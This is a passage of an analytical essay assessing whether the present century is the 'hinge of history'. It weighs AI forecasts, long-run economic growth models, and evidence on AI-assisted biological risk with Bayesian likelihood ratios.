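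Their most interesting case depends on the United States and China not yet knowing who will lead when superintelligence arrives. Each might therefore gain from promising to share power if it wins. A country that values each additional share of the world's resources less than the one before would prefer a guaranteed 20% of them to a 20% chance of getting them all. Once the winner is known, it no longer has this reason to share. More knowledge would therefore remove the opportunity, the opposite of what MacAskill's argument from history would lead us to expect.

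The winner might still break its promise. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that early rules about space might prove irrelevant, but he thought they could also be crucial, because other countries would find it easier to threaten a state that was clearly breaking the law. It is even less certain how much one more diplomat or campaigner could add to such an agreement. These cases show that some opportunities exist only before the transition. To establish L, they would also have to show that people now can use those opportunities.

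### How much of the case for T and D carries over to L

If the AI transition happens by 2036 and completely settles the future, much of L follows. Nearly everyone who could influence the transition is alive today, so any real ability to steer it would give some people alive now more leverage than anyone born later. The test in MacAskill's chapter is whether our lifetimes offer far more leverage than the times after we die, so on this point T and D support the view he argued against.

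The remaining doubt is whether anyone can steer the transition in a direction they have good reason to think better. AI progress provides very little evidence about that. METR's time horizons would look much the same whether outside safety work was highly effective or useless, so their likelihood ratio for L, given T and D, is close to 1.

The record of earlier attempts is better evidence. In 2012 and 2013 MacAskill attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thought the subject too fanciful to have much effect. He now says the work has been enormously influential in how people discuss AI. So a few people with few resources changed the debate years in advance. But nobody yet knows whether Bostrom's work has made a good long-run outcome more likely. By making AI seem important, it could also have drawn in people who wanted to build it quickly.

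Strong evidence that AI will arrive very soon could count against L. People could finish few treaties, train few researchers and replace few leaders in two years, whereas ten years would give them time to do all three, though with more competition from others with the same aims. The evidence for T therefore supports L most if it points to a date near enough that later generations will be too late, but far enough off that people can still prepare.

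L needs more support if D is only partly true. Suppose this century settles a third of what is still open about the value of the future, as MacAskill estimates, and a later century settles just as much, but with ten times as many resources as today already going into steering the outcome. On the logarithmic formula, an altruist in that century would have more leverage than one today only if they were more than ten times as likely to use their resources well. Since their chance of doing so can't exceed 100%, the chance for an altruist today would have to be below 10%.

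## Fast economic growth as evidence of a hinge

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, far faster than it did for almost all of history, and it can't keep growing at that rate for more than a small fraction of the millions of years that civilisation might last. This makes the present unusual regardless of any forecast about AI, and MacAskill calls it the strongest argument for thinking that we live at an unusually influential time. A separate argument uses the long record of accelerating growth to predict much faster growth this century.

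### Why present growth can't last

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that physics rules out another ten thousand years of growth at today's rate. The world economy was then doubling about every 15 years. At that rate, it would be 10^200 times as large after ten thousand years, but our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes these numbers.

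MacAskill repeats the calculation with growth of just 2% a year, which still multiplies the economy by about 10^86 in 10,000 years. By his count, that would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Hanson's count of atoms gives 10^16 instead, but the difference hardly matters, because at 2% a year the economy grows a thousandfold in about 350 years. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that 2% growth would reach a limit after 8,200 years, when each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's and nobody could yet have travelled beyond the galaxy to reach more atoms.

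Econlib (2009) objected that economics is about value, not matter. If people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, everyone could rule a simulated utopia, and a shortage of atoms need not stop growth. Hanson doubted that virtual experiences could ever be good enough, and the arithmetic supports him. Even if a simulated person needed only one atom, a year of that person's life would have to be worth more than everything the world now produces in a year for growth to continue.

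Toby Ord made a subtler objection in 2009, quoted in a forum thread on *This Can't Go On*. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has finitely many distinguishable states, but we can know that a limit exists without knowing how large it is. That is correct, and the true limit could be far above 10^70. But because growth compounds, squaring the limit only doubles the time it takes to reach it. A limit of 10^140 would end 2% growth after about 16,000 years, and growth at that rate for a million years would need a limit of about 10^8,600.

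Growth might also slow without stopping. *This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario* calculates that growth of 0.17% a year could continue for 25,000 years even if an economy needs a great deal of matter. This is compatible with the limits argument, which shows only that growth near today's rate is brief.

### Which centuries the argument picks out

MacAskill says that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000 years around us. Spread evenly over those years, 10% comes to 0.1% per century. If fast growth lasts only 1,000 years, the figure is 1% per century, and if it lasts 300 years, about 3%.

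Fast economic growth is strong evidence for H by one measure. Suppose civilisation lasts a million centuries and only a hundred of them have fast growth. A century picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. If the hinge has a 10% chance of being one of them, living in a time of fast growth favours H by a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. That is ten times MacAskill's usual ceiling, but people are much less likely to be wrong about whether the economy is growing than about their own importance.

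MacAskill argues that the hinge is more likely to fall in a period of fast growth because, if particular technologies decide the future, a time of fast progress is more likely to produce one of them. Karnofsky notes that 553 of the 654 pages in Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery cover the years after 1500, though such books may favour the recent past.

We can apply the same reasoning if growth later slows. Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year for 1,000 years and then at 0.17% for 25,000, and that decisive inventions are equally likely to come in any doubling of output. The fast period has about 29 doublings and the slow one about 61, so we should expect roughly a third of the decisive inventions in the fast period. A given decisive invention is about 12 times as likely to come in any one fast century as in any one slow century. But it is equally likely to come in each of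 the ten fast centuries, so this gives us no reason to favor the twenty-first over the twenty-third.

MacAskill's main caveat is also that fast growth distinguishes the next few thousand years from the millions that may follow, but H depends mostly on whether we have more leverage than people in the next few centuries. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, reports that a common reaction to his argument is "Call me in a few thousand years I guess". Altruists deciding whether to save could fairly say the same, especially since fast change makes long-term plans less reliable.

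### Hanson's growth modes

To single out this century, defenders of H need growth to do something special soon. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, gave one reason to think it might. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady rate of growth. In the version he prefers, there are three:

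| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

A new growth mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows. Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply because both needed the same land and labour. Industry has taken over more gradually because better machines help farmers and better farming frees workers for factories. This is why the whole economy still took about 15 years to double when Hanson wrote, rather than industry's 6.3 years.

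Economic output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brings a similar speedup, the economy will double every one to two weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century.

Hanson's estimates of when the next growth mode will arrive are much weaker. If the economy grows by about the same factor in the current mode as it did in earlier ones, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. Both methods rely on only two earlier human modes. Hanson also tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth in the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the model put the transition to industry 40 years too late.

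### Roodman's curve

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC instead of separate modes. Leaving out its random shocks, his model is:

growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B*

The constant *s* sets the overall speed. If *B* is 0, growth is steady, and if *B* is above 0, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates that *B* is about 0.55, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. All the doublings from any point on therefore take a finite time, about 3.2 times the length of the first, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. Roodman's median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. The updated version of his paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), has the same median.

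Nobody expects output to become infinite, and similar curves have failed before. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended a curve for world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. But the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that growth is unstable and that the model must break down at some point. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, output exploded and then collapsed. Although infinite output is impossible, the model's prediction that growth will speed up before that point may still be correct.

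He also explains why growth might accelerate. Imagine an economy that starts with one unit of technology and one unit of other inputs, such as workers and machines. Its output is the product of the two, and each generation both increase by the amount of that output. Output goes from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764. If technology stays fixed, output only doubles each generation. Growth accelerates because a richer economy produces more ideas, which everyone can use at once.

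But the curve fits the last two centuries poorly. Roodman fitted the model to earlier data and simulated what should have happened next. Actual output during the industrial revolution, in 1820, 1870 and 1913, was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while every figure since 1990 was unusually low.

### Why acceleration stopped

*Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years. The next five took 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. The one after that took 20 years, and the following one took more than 20. Acceleration seems to have stopped between 1960 and 1975.

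Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, has a good explanation of why growth sped up and then steadied. For thousands of years, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. Income per person in the most advanced economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2% a year. Sustaining that rate has taken a rapidly growing number of researchers, because ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson thinks stagnation is highly plausible as population growth slows.

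AI could restore the loop if it can replace human workers and researchers, since people can use extra output to build more AI. Davidson therefore finds growth above 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he notes that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of such growth by 2043. Davidson's explanation suggests this date is too early unless capable AI arrives soon, because the model assumes the old loop still works.

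Most economists don't seem to expect explosive growth. In the survey Davidson found most useful, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. The survey gave them figures only for the twentieth century and had no questions about explosive growth or advanced AI. Their answers are good evidence about growth if the economy keeps working as it does now, but whether it will is in dispute.

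A slowdown in growth makes a spike less likely, but it also shortens the period of fast growth, so each century in that period gets a larger share of whatever probability the limits argument provides. However, if fast growth began around 1800 and fades by 2100, two of its three centuries are already over.

### Doubts about the early data

Most estimates of output before 1500 are really estimates of population. Roodman's series begins with $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people times a bare subsistence income of $400 each. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

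Errors of this size can change the shape of the curve. DeLong's figures show output doubling between 1 AD and 1000 and again by about 1570, so growth appears to speed up. If true output in 1 AD was half the estimate, the economy grew fourfold in the first thousand years and growth then slowed. If it was twice the estimate, output did not grow in the first millennium.

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth accelerated steadily before modern times. Radiocarbon evidence he collected suggests that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. Instead of accelerating steadily, growth may have followed Hanson's three modes, or surged at the start of each era and then slowed. Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative is that growth in each era followed no simple pattern but stayed below some rough upper bound.

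Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* is 1, which would mean that the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Any value above 0 still leads to infinite output in finite time. But he conceded that growth may well have accelerated in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

If growth accelerated in separate episodes, another acceleration is still possible, and Hanson's version predicts a more extreme one than Roodman's. But the main reason for expecting it in the 2040s is gone. A smooth curve can be extrapolated to a date, but two or three jumps, each with its own cause, are little evidence of when the next will come.

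### Growth in 2025 and 2026

AI has not visibly changed world growth so far. SUFE's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* (2026), in a newsletter from a university in Shanghai, put growth in 2025 at 2.7%, as forecasters had predicted in January 2025, and forecast that it would stay near that rate through 2027. Growth in 2025 was about half the roughly 5.5% a year implied by Hanson's preferred model, in which industry reaches half its full effect around 2020. It was about a third of the roughly 8% that Roodman's curve implies for that year.

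Forecasts of how AI will affect economic growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios, starting from growth of 2.07% a year. In the most cautious, AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year for ten years, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In a more optimistic one, it adds 0.68 points. In a third, which draws on an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth climbs steadily to 18% a year by 2045. The world economy would then be more than six times its present size, compared with about one and a half times if growth stayed at 2.07%.

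Normal growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against the third scenario, because world output would look normal for several years even if a spike had begun in one small sector. If a fully automated sector made up 0.1% of world output and doubled every year, it would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.8 in the fourth, and more than 6 in the seventh. A commenter on Garfinkel's paper described AI-driven growth similarly.

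A hinge might also come without a spike in growth. The same 2026 paper includes Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. A group that used AI to seize power could likewise determine the future before growth sped up.

### A spike before a later hinge

If the hinge were three centuries away, we would probably still see growth much like today's. Suppose fast growth lasts 1,000 years and the hinge falls at a random point within it. The chance that growth was already fast 300 years before the hinge is then 70%. Today's growth is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the hinge is now as it is if the hinge is three centuries away. This ratio is 1.03 if fast growth lasts 10,000 years, and it reaches 4 only if fast growth lasts as little as 400 years.

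Growth above 30% a year would be better evidence. If the hinge is this century, such growth might have a 60% chance of occurring this century, allowing for catastrophes and seizures of power that come first. If the hinge is a few centuries off, 20% seems reasonable. AI could still cause a boom without settling anything, as the nineteenth century's acceleration apparently settled nothing. But a boom would also bring later inventions forward. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year would reach the limits to growth within about 250 years, and one doubling every month within 20. A hinge long after such a boom would have to be something that faster growth can't speed up, such as a slow political change or the settlement of distant galaxies.

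If those guesses are right, a spike in growth is three times as likely if the hinge is this century as it is if the hinge comes a few centuries later. But no spike has happened yet, and predictions of one are weaker evidence. Some extrapolate from past output, which would look the same in both cases, so they don't favor either date. Predictions that rely on AI mostly reuse the evidence for T.

An altruist who saves until growth takes off might have very little time to spend the money. In Hanson's illustration of a new mode, the growth rate in 2041 is just 6% higher than before, so an economy growing at 3% would grow at about 3.2%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

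## Whether AI, biotechnology and growth are one piece of evidence or three

Besides fast growth, defenders of the hinge hypothesis point to capable AI and to biotechnology that could let a small group start a pandemic. Together, these three signs may be weaker evidence that we live at a special time than they seem, because someone who knew about two of them might already have expected the third, and evidence that we already expected adds little.

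### When likelihood ratios multiply

The likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent both when H is true and when H is false, meaning that in each case learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Otherwise, the second piece's ratio should be calculated given the first, as it is when a detail is added to vague evidence.

Five drug trials count as five pieces of evidence if any errors in them are independent. If all five teams used the same faulty blood test, a false result in one trial makes false results in the others likely.

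The numbers in this illustration are invented. If H is true, we certainly live in a period of fast technological change, and if H is false, there is a 2% chance that we do. Within such a period, AI, biotechnology and growth each have a 90% chance of producing a striking sign if H is true and a 45% chance if it is false. Outside such a period, each has a 1% chance. Given whether H is true and whether we live in such a period, the signs are independent of one another.

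| Signs seen | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Joint ratio | Added by the latest sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 1.88% | 48 | × 48 |
| Two | 81% | 0.41% | 195 | × 4.1 |
| Three | 73% | 0.18% | 400 | × 2.0 |

Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of about 48. Multiplying the three gives about 110,000, but the correct joint ratio is about 400. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the correct ratio raises the probability of H to about 0.4%, whereas multiplying would make H slightly more likely than not.

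The first sign strongly supports H mainly because it is evidence that we live in the fast period. If H is false, the probability that we live in one rises from 2% to 48% after one sign and to 98% after two. The period is then almost certain, so the third sign only doubles the odds of H, because it is twice as likely in a fast period if H is true as if H is false. The total is the same if we give the period a ratio of 50 and each sign a ratio of 2. Anyone whose starting probability already reflects how fast technology is changing should therefore multiply their odds by 8 rather than 400.

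Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Suppose two signs each have a 50% chance of appearing if H is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 5. If they are independent, their joint ratio is 25. If each always accompanies the other when H is true, but they are independent when H is false, the joint ratio is 50. A defender of H could argue that AI and biotechnology fit the second case, because together they create dangers that neither creates alone. But this works only if the pairing is much less common when H is false, and the two technologies have common causes that would bring them together whether or not H is true.

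### Causes that the signs share

Cheap computing is one of those causes. It made modern AI possible, and biologists use it to read and compare genomes. Both fields also need many trained scientists and an economy rich enough to pay them. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Carl Shulman suggested that we should spread the chance of a lock-in over levels of technology more than over calendar dates. A civilisation that reaches our level will probably have capable computers, some command of genetics and a recent history of growth, whether its hinge comes then or 500 years later.

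Growth is therefore more a measure of the fast period itself than a third sign. If we treat it that way in the illustration, growth has a ratio of 50, AI and biotechnology each multiply that by 2, and the combined ratio is 200. The large ratio for fast growth, which comes from the limits argument, already includes much of what makes the other two signs surprising.

Forecasts of a future growth spike overlap with the AI evidence even more directly. Davidson's forecast depends on capable AI, so it adds only his economic model to the evidence for T, the claim that transformative AI is near.

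MacAskill's essay also lists five arguments for H that don't depend on any particular technology. Two concern growth, and two concern living on a single planet, which makes people unusually able to cooperate and unusually easy to wipe out. The fifth is that humanity is early in its history, when any civilisation would probably still live on one planet. MacAskill sensibly judges the arguments' combined force instead of giving each a likelihood ratio and multiplying.

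### Biological risk that runs through AI

The recent evidence about biotechnology comes largely from AI companies. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reported in June 2025 that OpenAI expected its next models to reach the "High" level in biology on its own risk scale, meaning they could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who wanted to make biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 could not rule out a comparable level of help, so the company released the model with stricter safeguards (*System card*, 2025). Google also took more precautions that year.

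A company can fail to rule out a danger because its model is dangerous or because its tests are too easy. The tests did seem to be getting too easy. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that on a widely used test of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. Both results measure how well models answer questions about experiments, which is different from getting an experiment to work.

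Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that difference with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

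AI access did not help people complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

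This is weaker evidence against AI-assisted biology than the headline suggests, because so few people in either group finished. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Given nine successes in total, a split of four to five is about three times as probable if AI makes no difference as if AI multiplies the success rate by the factor they predicted. That likelihood ratio of about 3 against the forecasters' prediction is similar to the ratio for the barely significant drug trial that MacAskill uses as a benchmark.

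Readers also disagreed about why AI had helped so little. Some thought the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily get from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded. The notebooks showed that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so up to 41% of them succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

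This finding makes the biological danger look more serious and ties it more closely to AI. Better models would have changed little if practical skill had been the whole barrier. But if bad advice was a large part of it, the danger rises with the same improvements that raise AI's scores elsewhere, so someone who has seen those scores can already infer much of the increase in danger.

Assessments from 2026 show how closely AI and biotechnology have become linked. On 30 October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. It has the same weights, or internal parameters, as the company's general model GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI added no biological training data and changed only which questions the model answers and who may use it. On a test of risky biological knowledge,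 the biology version refused 9% of the questions and the general version refused 29%. OpenAI rated the biology version High, one level below its top rating of Critical.

A High rating in biology adds almost no evidence for H if we have already counted GPT-6 Astra as evidence for T. Suppose a model that capable would be rated High in biology with a probability of 95% if H is true and 90% if H is false. The rating then has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1.

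Evidence about the other developers' models also doesn't show a simple rise in danger. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 could help people make known biological or chemical weapons but not novel ones. In September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the company said that Claude Opus 4, which it had released cautiously in 2025, had been unable to give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous biological research. This doesn't contradict its earlier worry, which mainly concerned novices, but the caution in 2025 was evidence of uncertainty more than of danger. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of OpenAI's November 2026 model, found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump.

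### Biological danger without AI

People tried to use disease as a weapon long before computers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a 1763 proposal by Jeffery Amherst, a British commander in North America, to infect Native Americans with smallpox through blankets. By the early twentieth century governments were developing biological weapons, and Shulman notes that forward-looking people then seriously feared that an engineered plague could cause an apocalypse.

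Small groups that want to kill many people also predate AI. Several biosecurity specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Because sarin is a chemical, the attack shows that the motive existed but not that a small group could have started a pandemic. Successful biological attacks have been very rare. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have the necessary expertise.

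This history makes biotechnology partly independent of AI as evidence, because state weapons programmes don't depend on AI progress. But such programmes also existed in 1930 and could exist in 2300. We would expect to see them now whether the hinge is now or three centuries away, so their likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1. The fears of the early twentieth century are further reason for caution, because informed people then could also have thought that they lived in the decisive period for engineered disease.

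The biological evidence that is clearly separate from AI is mostly old, and much of the new evidence involves AI. Cheaper laboratory tools are the main exception. Sequencing has made the genomes of many organisms widely available, gene editing is far easier than it was 20 years ago, and people can spend a few hundred dollars on kits for growing some proteins and viruses. These changes would have happened without chatbots, though they and AI both depend on computing and general scientific progress.

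Specialised biological models fall between the two. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models trained on genomes designed 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Such models can be quite small, so they might keep improving even if general-purpose systems stalled. But they rely on much the same methods and chips, so a general setback for AI would probably slow both.

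### The same people make the arguments

Signs with separate causes can still share a mistake if the same people interpret them. MacAskill opens his essay by crediting eight people with influencing its ideas, above all Holden Karnofsky and Shulman. Shulman also helped write the most detailed case for lock-in. Karnofsky argued that this may be the most important century, and he co-ran Open Philanthropy when it published Davidson's work on AI timelines and on explosive growth, as well as Roodman's growth model. The AI and growth arguments therefore come partly from the same organisation. MacAskill drew on the same people to argue against H, so sceptics can't treat agreement among themselves as independent confirmation either.

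The measurements overlap as well. METR produces the best-known chart of AI progress, and one of the biology trial's senior authors works there. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial, although the funders had no authority over its design. OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed up to £200 million to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The same beliefs about AI therefore influence which biological questions people investigate, although this doesn't make the results wrong.

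In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere worries that a small, intelligent community has spent years finding reasons to fear advanced AI, while no comparable community has spent as long looking for reasons against. Someone who finds the idea absurd usually moves on to something else, so the best sceptical case may never be made. Members of his forecasting group compared this to religious apologetics, where believers can have an answer to every common objection simply because they have spent more time on the subject.

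We can put rough numbers on this effect. Suppose each person who looks for an argument for H has a 2% chance of finding one that is convincing but wrong. If one person looks, a convincing argument can have a likelihood ratio of up to 50. If 50 people look, the chance that at least one finds a wrong but convincing argument is 64%, and the ratio can't exceed about 1.6. These ratios apply when we know only that a convincing argument exists. Readers who can check its steps have better evidence. Some of Sempere's colleagues pointed out that defenders of evolution, who are right, also have long lists of replies to creationists.

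A shared error weakens a combined case much more than separate errors do. In the illustration, if each of the three signs has its own 1% chance of looking convincing by mistake, the joint ratio falls only from 400 to about 385. If instead there is a 1% chance of a single mistake that makes all three look convincing, such as a habit of treating any powerful new technology as decisive, the ratio falls to about 62. Adding more signs can't fix this, because the same mistake would make them look convincing too.

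Hong and colleagues' trial is some evidence that the community isn't simply finding what it looks for. People worried about biological risk helped to run it, and forecasters expected a large effect, but the researchers published a null result. Growth figures are even less prone to this bias, since national statisticians collect them for other purposes. But a correct growth figure isn't evidence about the hinge without an argument that fast growth makes a time influential, and that argument comes from the same community as the others.

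### How biotechnology could count separately

The best case for counting biotechnology separately is that it offers another way for H to be true. AI might settle the future by entrenching a regime or a set of values, but a pandemic might do so by killing everyone, and people could lower that risk without affecting how the AI transition turns out. A separate route adds to the probability of H instead of multiplying its odds. Suppose the AI case gives H a probability of 5%, and worlds where only a biological catastrophe makes this the hinge add a further 1%, for a total of 6%. Treating biotechnology as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 48 would instead raise 5% to about 72%.

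The three signs are also measured separately, so an error in one wouldn't carry over to the others. A flaw in METR's tasks, for example, wouldn't distort an estimate of world output or change whether a novice can grow cells. Together the signs leave little doubt that technology is changing unusually fast, which most people already accept. They are much weaker evidence on the harder question of whether this fast period contains the hinge.

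Some new observations could still add a good deal of evidence. Researchers could repeat Hong and colleagues' experiment every few years with novices who have no AI. If the share who succeed doubled from 6.6%, laboratory biology itself would have become easier. To detect a change of that size reliably, they would need more than 300 people each time, four times as many as in the original group. Repeating the AI half of the trial with current models would show whether better advice now helps novices in the laboratory, but people who follow AI closely could partly predict that result from the models' test scores.

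Faster growth would add more evidence if it occurred in countries or industries that hardly use AI, because the AI evidence gives no reason to expect it there. A funder could test for a shared error by paying capable sceptics to work full-time for several years on the case against H. If they found no serious flaw, the arguments for H would deserve more trust than they do now, when most of the people who have examined them closely are sympathetic to them.

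Whether biological danger makes the present special depends most directly on progress in defence. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that people can use the same knowledge to make a biological weapon as to make an antidote or a vaccine. If vaccines and early detection came to outpace new pathogens permanently, the dangerous period would be short and we would be living in it, as the Time of Perils view requires. If attackers kept the advantage, the danger could be just as great in 2200, and biotechnology would give no reason to think that we have more leverage than people will have then.

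## Numerical estimates of the hinge hypothesis given AI forecasts

Few people have published a probability for the hinge hypothesis, and their figures range from 0.1% to 30%. Most of them start from a prior and ask how far the evidence should move it. With AI forecasts, one can instead multiply the probabilities of T, D and L, which gives a much higher figure than the most sceptical priors seem to allow.

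### The published figures

In a footnote to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%. He reached this range by judgement and didn't say how much each unusual feature of our time contributed. He also reported that many longtermists he knew (people who think the long-run future matters most) would put the chance above 30%.

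In his later chapter, MacAskill guesses that Parfit would have given the hinge hypothesis a probability of more than 10%. Parfit seems to have thought that we are among the most influential people ever if civilisation survives the next few centuries, and he probably didn't think its destruction was extremely likely. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* criticises the chapter for not giving MacAskill's own prior or final probability.

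Ord's prior that this century is the hinge of history was 5%, or 2.5% on his preferred variant, and he thought the available evidence could easily raise it above 10%. Reaching 10% takes very little evidence, since it requires a likelihood ratio of 2.1 from a prior of 5%, or 4.3 from 2.5%.

MacAskill objected that Ord's method gives probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose there will only ever be three people, and each uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of being the most influential. The first says 1/2. The chances that the second or the third is the most influential are then 1/6 and 1/12, for a total of 3/4, although one of the three must be. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule when the total population is known, but would use it when nobody knows how many people will follow, or when an early event rules out later ones, as extinction and lock-in do. This answers the objection,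 but it means his 5% is the chance of a pivotal event, which is not quite the chance of H.

Carl Shulman's comments imply a figure between those of MacAskill and Ord. Another commenter assumed a 10% chance that the most influential person lives while most of humanity is still on Earth, and that about 100 billion people live in that period. Shulman replied that the question was about our century, not one person, and that about 1 in 13 of the people who have ever lived are alive today. Multiplying 10% by 1/13 gives about 0.8%, but Shulman thought the 10% was too low.

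In 2021 Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another". He didn't derive this from a formula, and one critic complained that he never defined importance in a way that lets us compare centuries. Karnofsky also forecast about a two-thirds chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. If AI was the only reason for his estimate, the two figures imply a 22% to 45% chance that its arrival by then would make this the most important century.

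| | Claim | Probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2019 | This century is the most influential ever | 0.1% to 1% | Uniform prior, then judgement |
| Ord, 2019 | A pivotal event happens this century | 2.5% or 5% before the evidence, above 10% after it | Prior that declines with time |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | This is the most important century in some sense | 15% to 30% | Judgement, with AI forecasts as the main evidence |

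None of these is exactly an estimate of H. A century includes people who haven't been born yet, so "this century" is easier to satisfy than "people alive now". But MacAskill's version requires our century to beat every century in the past and the distant future, which H does not.

### How far a likelihood ratio moves each prior

Bayes' rule gives these final probabilities:

| Starting probability | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 10,000 |
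|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | 34% | 84% | 99.8% |

With a likelihood ratio of 100, which MacAskill regards as the most that the appearance of a hinge could justify, the probability of the hinge hypothesis ranges from one in a million to 84%, depending on the prior. People who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree widely about the hypothesis.

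The researcher Gregory Lewis used this kind of arithmetic to question MacAskill's position. The chapter's more generous prior is 1 in 100 million, and its discussion suggests that the arguments about AI and other dangers have a ratio below 100, which gives a probability of at most about 1 in a million. Lewis asked whether MacAskill really believed that, since it would mean almost completely dismissing the idea that AI could soon settle the future. MacAskill answered that his estimate was still about 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% from 1 in 100 million takes a ratio of about 100,000, so a factor of at least 1,000 must come from something other than the arguments about particular dangers. MacAskill said it came from our being early, on a single planet, and in a time of fast growth.

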